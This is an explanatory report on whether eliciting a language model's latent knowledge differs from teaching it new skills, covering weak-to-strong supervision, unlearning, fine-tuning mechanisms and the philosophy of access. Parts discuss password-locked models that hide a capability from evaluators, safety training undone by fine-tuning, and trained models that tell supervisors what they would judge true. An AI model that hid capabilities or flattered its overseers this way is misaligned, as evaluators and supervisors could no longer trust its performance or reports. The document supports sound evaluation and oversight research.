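# Whether the distinction between eliciting knowledge and learning new skills is well defined

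## What the question asks and where it arose

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, which lets it continue a passage, answer a question or write code. When further training or a better instruction raises a model's score on some task, researchers usually explain the gain either as elicitation, meaning that the model was made to show knowledge or skill it already had, or as learning (or teaching), meaning that it gained knowledge or skill it had lacked. Research on AI safety and on training methods often uses both terms, usually without defining them, and researchers disagree about whether there is a definite difference between them.

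Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of school mathematics problems, and 70% after training on a thousand worked solutions. A thousand solutions are far too few to teach an untrained network English, arithmetic and how to set out a calculation, so the model must have already had most of what it now uses. But training also changed something, since the model failed on half of the problems before training and solves them now.

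### What people do to a language model

A model begins with random weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text through the model and adjust the weights so that it gives a slightly higher probability to each word that actually comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes billions or trillions of examples, and weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a pretrained model, or base model, which continues text fluently but does not readily follow instructions.

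Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a narrower task. In one method, developers collect example inputs paired with the outputs they want, and the writers of the examples decide what counts as a good answer. The developers then adjust the weights to make those outputs more probable.

Reinforcement learning from a checkable reward does not train the model on written answers. Instead, the model makes its own attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one, for example by comparing the final number with the correct one or by running tests on the code. Training then makes whatever led to a correct attempt more likely. Developers use this method for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. If no attempt is correct, the method has nothing to reinforce, which is one reason people suspect that it mostly brings out abilities the model already had.

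Prompting changes the text given to a model without changing its weights. The user can reword the instruction or put a few solved examples before the question.

Sampling is the step that turns probabilities into an actual answer. The same question can produce a wrong answer on one run and a right one on the next, so researchers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

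pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that gets a problem right once in a hundred tries has a pass@1 of 1%, but its pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 tries, is about 92%. Pass@k with a large k can therefore help detect a hidden skill that a single try would nearly always miss. It can also mislead in both directions. Random guessing on a four-option question gives a pass@16 of 99%, so Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes checking some of the successful attempts for sound reasoning. And no finite number of failures can show whether an answer has zero probability or is merely very improbable.

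Probing examines a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. A researcher records the activations for, say, a few thousand true and false statements and trains a small predictor, called a probe, to tell from them which statements are true. If the probe also works on new statements, the activations carry information about truth, regardless of what the model writes when asked.

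In this report, a readout is any way of getting performance on a task from a model, such as a prompt, a probe, a batch of samples or a training run. Its budget is the limit on how many samples, examples or hours of computation it can use.

### A student that outdoes its teacher

In December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which described experiments that raised the question clearly. The team wanted to know how people could supervise future models more capable than themselves. Nobody could test this directly, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

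First they fine-tuned the small model on correct labels for a task, which made it the weak teacher, and collected its predictions on fresh examples, errors included. Then they fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those predictions. Finally they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to get a ceiling. Their measure, performance gap recovered, places the student between the other two:

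PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling score − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A value of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well with flawed labels as with correct ones.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining computation. In nearly every pairing the student beat its teacher. On 22 language-classification tasks the students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles they recovered almost nothing with the smallest teachers but over 40% where teacher and student were close in size. On predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, they recovered around 10%. The team then changed the training objective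 to favour confident predictions by the student, even where these contradicted the label. Where teacher and student differed most in size, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The research group EleutherAI later tried several improvements to the set-up and found that only this one showed possible signs of helping consistently.

It is surprising that a student can outperform its teacher, because training pushes it to reproduce the teacher's labels, and with unlimited data it would reproduce the mistakes too. Burns and colleagues hoped that the labels taught the student little that was new. A model that can write complicated code presumably represents whether a piece of code does what the user wanted, so the teacher need only "elicit what the strong model already knows". On this account, even imperfect labels can pick out the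 right knowledge if the model already has it. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), which announced the work, expresses the same hope.

Some of the team's measurements fit the idea that training elicited knowledge the students already had. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. For the largest models, a prompt with five solved examples did about as well as fine-tuning on many of the tasks, and five examples are too few to teach much.

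Other measurements are harder to classify. A probe trained with correct labels on the strong model's activations reached 72% on average, against 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. When the team first fine-tuned the model on the teacher's flawed labels and then trained the probe, the probe reached 78%. Training on flawed labels had changed the model's internal representations so that correct answers were easier to extract. Researchers could describe this change as eliciting knowledge or as learning a better representation, and the results don't support one description over the other.

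The ceiling has a similar problem. Burns and colleagues treat it as representing everything the strong model knows, but they obtained it by fine-tuning on correct labels, and the dispute is about whether such training adds knowledge. They also warn that the pretraining data probably contained material similar to some of the test questions, which would make the relevant knowledge unusually easy to elicit.

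Later results support different answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar the teacher's and student's mistakes were. Across 12 pairs of models, students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the teacher's, and Goel and colleagues infer that teacher and student hold complementary knowledge. If the teacher passes on something the student lacked, that is teaching. But the correlation may have another cause. Early experiments by Burns and colleagues suggested that students do better when the teacher's errors are hard to imitate, and errors unlike the student's own may be harder to imitate. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a result that looks more like elicitation. A large student trained only on mathematics, guided by a small expert, and its score on a test of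 graduate-level science rose from 38.9 to 56.5. The mathematics training is very unlikely to have contained the science, though it may have taught a way of working that helps with science questions. Showing elicitation would require at least comparing such a student with one known to lack the scientific knowledge.

### Who needs an answer

Suppose an evaluator must judge whether a released model could help someone build a weapon, and the model fails her test. If the skill is latent, a person with little money and a handful of examples may be able to bring it out, but if it is absent, that person has to supply the missing expertise. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that two such models can have identical scores before any training, so she cannot tell from the failed test which one she has. *Bits That Count*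 reports cases in which a single training example unlocked a large part of a model's maximum performance. The form of release also matters, because people who reach a model only through a company's service may be limited to prompts, while people who have downloaded the weights can fine-tune it.

Someone who supervises a model more capable than they are cannot always check its answers. If the model already represents the truth, the supervisor needs a way to make it report that truth, and the model's answers need not be limited by what the supervisor can judge. But training on the supervisor's judgements may instead produce a model that predicts what the supervisor would say. A 2021 analysis by Paul Christiano and colleagues, restated in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), calls the first kind of model a "direct translator" and the second a "human simulator". They are hard to tell apart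 because they give the same answers wherever the supervisor can judge correctly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) draws on the same analysis to warn that better human feedback may not be enough. Elicitation also cannot recover knowledge that the model does not have.

Among scientists who study training, the dispute is mostly about reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better on a single try, but the base models often caught up when both had many tries. They concluded that the trained models' lines of reasoning were all present in the base models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at 256 tries too, after a procedure that added a teacher's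 guidance on problems the base model could barely solve or couldn't solve. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) attributes most gains to the trained model finishing its answer within the permitted length more often and getting it right more reliably. The trained model rarely solves a problem that its base model answered wrongly in all eight tries. A laboratory that believes the first and third of these papers has reason to spend its money on pretraining.

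### What "well defined" would require

To be well defined, the distinction should have a criterion that classifies every case, agrees with the classifications nobody disputes, and gives the same result when seemingly irrelevant choices change.

Some cases are undisputed. If developers hide a model's skill behind a password, the model still has the skill, and getting the model to use it without the password is elicitation. A network with random weights has no skill in French, so if it can produce French after training on French text, it has learned a new skill.

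Classifying every case is much harder. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across representative inputs, and possesses it if it does so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French-English dictionary is not. The definition doesn't settle intermediate cases, such as a prompt with twenty word pairs or a page of grammar, because applying it requires already knowing which prompts elicit a skill and which teach it. Greenblatt and colleagues call their account informal and say they know of no rigorous alternative.

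Borderline cases alone would not make the distinction useless, since "tall" has them too. The more serious problem is that "knowledge" and "capabilities" have no agreed meaning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) examines a dispute with this problem, over the claim that models acquire nearly all their knowledge in pretraining. Supporters can cite how few examples a model needs to adapt, and critics can cite how much training it needs to reach its best performance. As a result of the undefined terms, neither side has to concede.

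*What Outcome RL Buys* contains a good example of a seemingly irrelevant choice that affects the verdict. Under a tight length limit, a trained model answers many problems on which its base model runs out of room, which looks like learning. When both models are allowed longer answers, the base model closes most of that gap without any further training. If the length limit determines whether we say the model learned something new, then either the criterion is a bad one or the question was always about what the model can do within a given limit.

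Much of the disagreement is over which of the three requirements to keep, and there are five main views.

1. The difference is a fact about the pretrained model: the skill is in there or it is not, whether or not anyone has found a way to bring it out.
2. Knowledge is relative to the readout, so that one must always say under what conditions it is available, as Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, hold for people and as Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, hold for what a model can produce within a budget.
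3. The difference is a matter of degree, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure by the length of the shortest program that gets a pretrained model to a target score, with no principled point at which "short" ends.
4. The difference is a matter of degree with two distinct regimes, which Donoway and colleagues expect to show up in how much information a model absorbs from its training examples.
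5. The single question is really several, among them, for Qu, whether the base model can already produce whole solutions and whether it can carry out each of the steps.

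## The view that the difference lies in what the pretrained model contains

According to the first of the five views, a fact about the pretrained model determines whether training elicited a skill or taught it, even if an evaluator has no way to find out which happened.

### A skill behind a password

The clearest support comes from models deliberately trained to hide a skill. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a capable model to imitate good answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers when it did not. In the programming experiment, a model with seven billion parameters learned to write code as badly as one with a billion unless the prompt contained the password. The researchers know that the model still has the skill because the password makes the model use it.

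They then tried to recover the skill without the password. For programming and mathematics, where answers are long, fine-tuning on a single good solution often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter carries much less information than a worked solution. Training also improved performance on problems unlike the examples. A model trained on 512 solutions from one area of mathematics did about as well across the whole subject as one trained on 512 solutions from all areas. So little training is very unlikely to have taught the model the skill.

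Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It recovered most of the programming skill, but in mathematics the locked model imitated a model so weak that it produced few correct attempts to reinforce. When the team locked a model to produce random tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), reinforcement learning failed to recover the skill. These models could still use their skills when given the password, so a failed attempt at elicitation does not show that a skill is absent. We would expect this result if having a skill were a fact about the model and elicitation were only a way to discover it.

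A lock added late in training may be shallow. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch with the lock in place, on a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. These models needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though still not much. A bigger problem is that natural skills have no password. For example, when a little fine-tuning undoes a model's safety training, researchers have no password they could have used beforehand to check that the harmful skill survived that training.

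### Same outputs, different contents

A sceptic could reply that a password is just another input, and that the "hidden skill" is the model's behaviour on prompts that contain it. An experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, is harder to explain this way. They trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities in both languages, until the two agreed almost perfectly. The bilingual model then handled Korean about as badly as a model that had never seen any.

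When the team then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which had started from random weights and been trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean at about the same speed as the English-only model. An arithmetic experiment, with multiplication and division in place of Korean, gave the same result. The weights of the formerly bilingual model must therefore have held something that its outputs didn't reveal. But the model may have kept only some useful parts of its Korean and had to learn the rest again, so its speed doesn't show that it never lost the skill.

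For facts, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a definition that avoids this ambiguity. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose that it had been founded in 1949, and that the training text had said so. If a model has truly lost the fact, its weights should come out no differently in that case. In symbols, let Y be the answer, θ the weights after the original training and U(θ) the weights after someone has tried to remove the fact. The removal is complete when

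I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells you about another. The definition mentions no prompt, probe or budget.

Deeb and Roger used several published methods to make a model forget a set of facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events. To estimate whether the information remained in the model, they retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. They chose facts that nobody could infer from one another, so the retraining could not have taught the model the ones in the test. For every method that left the model's other knowledge largely intact, accuracy on the test facts still returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. The forgotten facts had mostly remained in the weights, and the retraining elicited them.

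This is the best evidence for the view, but the definition doesn't extend to skills. Deeb and Roger limit it to questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess, and dropped skill-based questions from one of their test sets. It makes sense to ask whether the weights would be different if the WHO had been founded a year later, but not whether they would be different if 17 × 24 were not 408. The definition also counts information that is too scrambled for anyone ever to use.

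### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Researchers have studied what happens to a model's skills by looking at what fine-tuning changes inside it. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) used small models whose abilities they had chosen. They compiled programs directly into the weights of some models and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, a model that could count the letter *a* in a string had to learn to count the letter *b*. In some versions of the training data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could either learn to count *b* or keep counting *a* and add one.

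Models that rarely had to count *b* in pretraining learned the shortcut. They stopped reporting the number of *a*'s, but a probe could still recover that number from their activations. When fine-tuning had adjusted the weights only gently, deleting 5 to 15 neurons made the model report the number again and lowered its score on the new task. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition on top of an intact skill a "wrapper".

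They ran a similar test on models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop using plot twists, then trained them to use twists again, alongside a control model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. In one comparison, both models started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of training, the model that had once written twists used them in 56% of its stories, and the control in 31%. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 75% and 81%. The control eventually did just as well, so the two models differed only in how quickly they improved at first.

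In the counting experiments, some models with little earlier practice also learned to count *b*. This happened when the shortcut worked only some of the time and fine-tuning made larger changes to the weights. So fine-tuning doesn't always produce a wrapper. If it did, the distinction would put every case on the same side and wouldn't be useful.

### What later work found in larger models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 looked for the same pattern in full-sized language models. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied models' tendency to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one because the prompt hints at it. In three models, eight attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) accounted for 69% to 92% of these switches. Most of the base models they tested already had the tendency when they read questions as plain text.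 Fine-tuning one of them on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations, none containing such a hint, produced the tendency in chat format too. That model then switched at least as often as one fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Since the conversations contained no hints, they are very unlikely to have taught the tendency. Gupta and colleagues claim only that later training did not build this mechanism, and it may well have changed others.

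Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, wanted models to follow a supplied document when it contradicts what they learned earlier. Before doing any training, they found a direction in the model's activations associated with this behavior. Subtracting the direction after training removed much of the improvement. Adding it to the starting model, without training, produced 35% of the largest improvement that training achieved. However, the starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so these results don't show that the pretrained model had the mechanism.

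For reasoning, the evidence depends on the training method. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared base models with versions trained to write out long chains of reasoning. For each pair they found 5 to 15 directions, each pushing the base model towards one kind of step, such as checking a result. They let the base model write the solutions while the trained model decided which direction to apply and when. This closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores on average when the trained model had learned by reinforcement, but only 11% when it had learned by imitating another model's solutions. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while imitation gives it new ones.

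The 76% figure needs some care, because the base model had a lot of help. The trained model chose when to intervene, and the team had fitted the directions to the trained model's own output. The directions did matter, since random ones lowered scores below those of the unaided base model. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the 11% may reflect their failure to find the right directions.

Two other studies found a similar contrast. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained the same base models on the same data by imitation and by reinforcement learning. Imitation quickly added many specialised internal features, while reinforcement learning largely kept the base model's features. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, found that imitation brought many new attention heads into use and reinforcement learning only a few. Their evidence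 that the new heads matter is mixed. Switching some of them off lowered a small model's score on a mathematics competition from 30.0 to 26.6 but raised a larger model's from 40.0 to 53.3.

The hardest result to classify concerns backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a direction, taken from a base model's activations, that reliably causes backtracking when added to the reasoning version of that model but not when added to the base model itself. The base model evidently had something that training later used for backtracking, perhaps a more abstract concept. The experiment can't settle whether the base model contained the skill, because that depends on whether an ingredient is enough or the whole mechanism must already work.

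### Defining the contents by what the model can produce

Li and Liu define what a model can do by its behaviour, so they don't have to identify mechanisms. A model's accessible support is the set of behaviours it can in practice produce within a finite budget. Training that only makes behaviours in this set more likely is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is what they call capability creation.

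Their argument starts from the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, which rewards good answers but penalises the model for drifting away from its starting point. Let p0(y|x) be the probability that the base model gives answer y to prompt x, let R(x,y) be the reward for that answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the new distribution q that maximises

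average reward − β × KL(q ‖ p0)

where KL measures how far q has moved from p0. The solution is

q*(y|x) ∝ p0(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side still has to be scaled to make the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. An answer whose old probability is exactly zero therefore stays at zero, whatever its reward.

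If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). With β = 0.1, this factor is e^10, or about 22,000. Halving β to 0.05 squares the factor, making it about 485 million.

| Chance of a correct answer before training | After training, β = 0.1 | After training, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 0.69 | over 0.9999 |
| 10^-8 | 0.0002 | 0.83 |

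Training can therefore turn an answer that the base model gives once in ten thousand tries into its usual answer, even though training has only reweighted answers the model could already give. An evaluator who drew 256 samples from the base model would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing that answer even once, and would probably conclude that the model couldn't do the task.

The formula describes an ideal end point, but a real training run can reinforce only the answers it samples. If the starting probability were 10^-4, a million attempts at the problem would produce about a hundred correct answers. At 10^-8, there would be only a 1% chance of producing any, so the run would almost certainly never reach the 0.83 in the table unless practice on other problems had first made success more likely.

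Li and Liu sort the effects of training into four regimes:

- **Demonstration-covered elicitation.** The base model already produces the behaviour under ordinary sampling, and training makes it more consistent. Much training in format and style is of this kind.
- **Tail reweighting.** The behaviour is rare but turns up in a large enough batch of samples, and training makes it common. The resulting jump in scores is easy to mistake for a new skill.
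- **Barrier-crossing discovery.** Success requires a series of unlikely intermediate steps, so ordinary sampling can't be relied on to get there. Training has to be combined with something that changes how the model generates its attempts, such as search, rewards for intermediate steps or the use of tools.
- **Unsupported regimes.** The base model gives the behaviour no probability at all, so there is nothing to reweight, and the model needs new information or a different kind of training.

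Under this scheme, training on solutions written by a much better model can make new behaviours reachable, which fits what Venhoff and colleagues found, while reinforcement learning under a strong penalty can only amplify what the base model already does. The scheme therefore doesn't equate imitation with elicitation or reinforcement learning with discovery. Some researchers object that reinforcement learning plainly does create capabilities, and in some experiments it takes a model past its base model's sampling limit. Li and Liu accept that it can contribute, but they attribute the new capabilities to the search, feedback or new information that accompanies the reward.

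### Why the budget matters

Language models compute probabilities with softmax, a function that gives every possible next token, and therefore every finite sequence of tokens, a probability above zero. Even a network with random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a particular ten-token French sentence a probability of very roughly 1 in 10^47. If any probability above zero counted as support, all training would be elicitation, including teaching French to that network.

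Li and Liu concede this, and call strict support "too weak for capability analysis". They reply that what matters is whether a model can practically produce a behaviour with limited sampling, search and training. They describe accessible support as a diagnostic concept that has no single correct measurement and is relative to the base model, decoding method, evaluation signal and computing budget. They therefore ask researchers to explain how a gain came about, as well as report its size.

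That advice is sensible, but following it means giving up the claim that the difference is a fact about the pretrained model alone. Earlier in their paper, Li and Liu place the boundary between elicitation and creation at the point where p0 reaches zero and the formula breaks down. In a softmax model p0 never reaches zero, so the boundary has to depend on the budget. Extreme cases are still clear, because no realistic budget would get French out of the random network. But a large laboratory may be able to reach a behaviour with a probability of 10^-8 when nobody else can.

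Whether a model can find a solution depends on how its attempts are checked as well as how many it gets. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten. If only whole solutions are checked, about one attempt in ten billion succeeds. If a checker confirms each correct step before the model goes on, the model needs about ten tries per step, or a hundred in all. The model's weights are the same in both cases, but finding the solution is practical only when each step is checked.

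Counting samples can give the wrong answer for a password-locked model. If the lock makes the model produce random tokens, an evaluator who doesn't know the password could sample for years without seeing a correct program, although adding that one word to the prompt would bring out the skill. To get this case right, the definition has to specify which prompts she may try, how much training she may do, and how many samples she may draw.

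## The view that knowledge is relative to the way it is read out

An evaluator who samples from a password-locked model without the password will report that it cannot program, and one who has the password will report that it can. On the second of the five views, both reports are correct but incomplete. "The model can program" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the readout, just as "the station is ten minutes away" is neither true nor false until someone specifies whether that means on foot or by car.

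### Phone books and access tables

The argument comes from the philosophy of mind. In the early 1980s, before anyone could search for phone numbers online, computer hackers prized reverse phone books, which list the same entries as ordinary ones but by number instead of name. Elga and Rayo explain that a hacker who had only a number and wanted to trick its owner into revealing something would first look up the owner's name and use it to gain the person's confidence. An ordinary phone book contains that name too, but it is hard to find from the number. In a book of 100,000 entries, a reader can find any name in 17 steps or fewer by repeatedly halving the remaining entries, while finding a given number takes about 50,000 steps on average.

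Memory can be lopsided in the same way. Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, whom he rarely sees. If someone asks him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he groans, scratches his head and can't come up with the name. Elga and Rayo describe people like Jack with an access table, which pairs each "elicitation condition", meaning a situation in which the person has to act or answer, with the information immediately available in it. An abridged table for Jack looks like this:

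| Elicitation condition | Information Jack can access |
|---|---|
| He hears a name and must give the apartment | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
| He hears an apartment number and must give the name | Nothing relevant |

If we know what Jack wants, we can use the table to predict what he will do. For example, he can deliver a letter addressed to Beatrice Ogden, but he can't greet her by name through the door of 23-H. For a language model, the natural rows of the table are readouts. A password-locked model needs at least two rows, one for prompts with the password and one for prompts without it.

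Elga and Rayo also ask whether any English word ends in the letters "mt". Most people have to think about it, although they have known for years how to spell "dreamt". Elga and Rayo argue that when people find the answer, they gain access to old information for a new purpose and probably learn nothing new. This makes the example an almost pure case of elicitation.

*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) gives a more formal version, in which each row of the table contains a set of probabilities instead of a list of facts. Someone working on the puzzle gives a high probability to "dreamt" being an English word with that spelling when they have the word in mind, but acts as if that probability were low when they don't. In each condition, the rational choice is the one with the highest expected value according to that row's probabilities. For a perfectly consistent person,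 the table has only one row and the rule becomes ordinary decision theory.

Access tables cover skills as well as facts. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with brain damage who can't report the angle of a slot or turn a card to match it, but turns the card correctly when asked to post it through. Cyclists usually begin a right turn by steering left, yet few can explain this and most will say the opposite. In both cases the information is available for one kind of action and not for another. Elga and Rayo suggest that the difference between knowing how to do something and knowing facts about it may be a difference of this kind.

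### Why it is hard to leave the conditions out

Elga and Rayo's main argument is that any description of Jack that tries to leave out conditions either predicts wrongly or brings them back in. An exam might have two questions, "Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment ___" and "The person in 23-H is ___", of which Jack can answer only the first. If we say he believes Beatrice lives in 23-H, we predict that he can answer both, and if we say he doesn't, we predict that he can answer neither.

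Two other ways of describing Jack still depend on which question he is asked. Perhaps he has no belief until he hears the first question, and acquires one then. Something about him beforehand must still explain why the answer came so easily. If we call this a memory, we have to say which questions let him recall it, and that list is another access table. Or perhaps Jack believes that "23-H" correctly fills the first blank without believing that "Beatrice Ogden" correctly fills the second. This only moves the dependence on the question into the content of the belief.

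Calling someone like Jack confused or uncertain doesn't help either. Suppose a witness confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups, but just as confidently helps a sketch artist draw a fat man with no beard. A second witness does the reverse. Both are confused about the beard, but they will behave differently, and we can distinguish them only by saying how each responds in each task.

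This shows that a list of facts is not enough to predict behaviour, but not that possessing information is relative. Elga and Rayo themselves write without qualification that Jack possesses the information about 23-H. A supporter of the first view could therefore accept every access table and define elicitation as better access to what a model already possesses.

On this view, it is hard to define what it means to possess knowledge. Requiring access in at least one condition is too weak, because one possible condition is being asked a question that contains its own answer, such as "Is 'dreamt' an English word ending in 'mt'?". Elga and Rayo reject the corresponding definition of belief. They would say that a person believes something if her access table predicts enough of the behaviour people ordinarily associate with that belief. How much is enough is vague and depends on which conditions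 the table includes.

Elga and Rayo want the conditions divided finely enough to account for as much of the person's rational behaviour as possible, but coarsely enough for the table to remain a reasonably systematic description. They don't require the rows to match parts of the brain. The table records whether information is quickly available and leaves open whether it was stored in advance or worked out when needed. Elga and Rayo also allow that different purposes may call for different tables, so an evaluator could choose the rows to match the kind of access that a model's users will have.

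### A measure of usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the same idea a mathematical form in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's information theory, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are almost useless to everyone else.

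The definition starts with a set V of predictors, the ones a particular observer is able to use. Each predictor f looks at some data X and gives a probability to every possible value of Y, the thing to predict. If f gave probability p to the value that turned out to be right, it pays a penalty of −log₂ p bits, which is 0 for a confident correct prediction and 1 for a prediction of 50%. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can achieve, or approach, when it sees X. H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest it can achieve without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

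I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

Suppose a model stores two independent bits, A and B, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. An observer who can't see A or B can do no better than assign a 50% probability to Y being 1, so H_V(Y|∅) is 1 bit. A linear predictor given both bits computes a score w₁A + w₂B + c and converts it into a probability that Y is 1. A score of zero gives a probability of 50%, and higher scores give higher probabilities.

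| A | B | Y | Linear score | A + B − 2AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | c | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + c | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + c | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + c | 0 |

A good linear predictor would need high scores in the two middle rows and low scores in the first and last. But the two middle scores have the same sum as the other two, w₁ + w₂ + 2c, whatever the weights. Any gain in one row therefore comes with a loss in another, and the loss is at least as large because the penalty for confident mistakes is so steep. The best linear predictor gives 50% every time, so H_V(Y|X) is still 1 bit and the usable information is 0.

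Now let the predictor multiply A by B. The expression in the last column equals Y in every row, so the predictions can get arbitrarily close to certainty. H_V(Y|X) falls to 0 and the usable information is 1 bit, although the stored bits are the same in both cases.

Shannon's mutual information is 1 bit for both observers, because A and B together settle Y. It therefore can't express the difference between them. It also can't increase through computation. For any function t,

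I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

a result known as the data processing inequality. Take multiplication questions with randomly chosen numbers. The text of each question already determines the answer, so by this measure a network that merely copied the question would hold as much information about the product as one that had worked it out. A measure like that is no help in deciding whether a model has learned to multiply.

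Decryption can increase usable information. If t is the decryption method and V is a set of ordinary language-processing programs, I_V(t(X)→Y) is larger than I_V(X→Y), which is close to zero. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, such a step creates no new information but makes existing information more usable. Unlike mutual information, usable information can also differ between X→Y and Y→X, so it suits the case of Jack and the phone books. Cryptographers likewise rely on functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

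Xu and colleagues show that usable information equals mutual information when V contains every possible function. Mutual information, which appears absolute, is therefore the information usable by an observer with unlimited computing power. This explains why Deeb and Roger's definition of a forgotten fact, which uses mutual information, counts a fact as not forgotten even when it is too scrambled for anyone to recover.

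Suppose further training gives the model a new component that outputs A + B − 2AB. For the linear observer, usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, so the model seems to have learned something. For the observer who can multiply, it was already 1 bit, and training only made the answer easier to get. A relativist accepts both descriptions, each for its own readout. Something similar may have happened when Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a model on flawed labels and this made a probe more accurate, although accuracy is only a rough guide to usable information.

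The relative measure is also more practical. Mutual information is hard to estimate for data with many dimensions, such as a model's activations, whereas Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated from samples, with an error that depends on how complex the predictors in V are. But usable information is an average over many cases, so it measures how useful the data are for a type of question, not whether a model knows a particular fact. For single cases, *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a pointwise version, which is negative when the predictor would have done better without the data.

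### What it takes to have a capability

A model can also get an answer right without having the relevant capability. Suppose a model is prompted to answer 57 to every question and is then asked for 23 + 34. It answers 57, which is correct, but this isn't evidence that it can add. Similarly, a person who has memorised which vases in a collection are forgeries will pass a test on that collection without being able to detect forgeries. So reliable success under some conditions isn't enough for a model to count as having a capability.

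The conditional analysis of capability deals with this using an old account of human ability, on which a person can do something if she would succeed when she tried. On this analysis, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across many test questions when it is "trying" to do the task. "Trying" here means only that the task is the best explanation of the output, and it requires neither consciousness nor intention.

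An evaluator can test whether a model is trying to answer a question by changing the prompt. If the model answered 57 because it added 23 and 34, then changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. The model that had to answer 57 to everything fails this test because its answer stays the same when the numbers change. The evaluator would run many questions under several sets of background conditions, discard the answers that were not attempts, and check how often the remaining ones are right. The result is weak evidence if she has to discard nearly all the answers.

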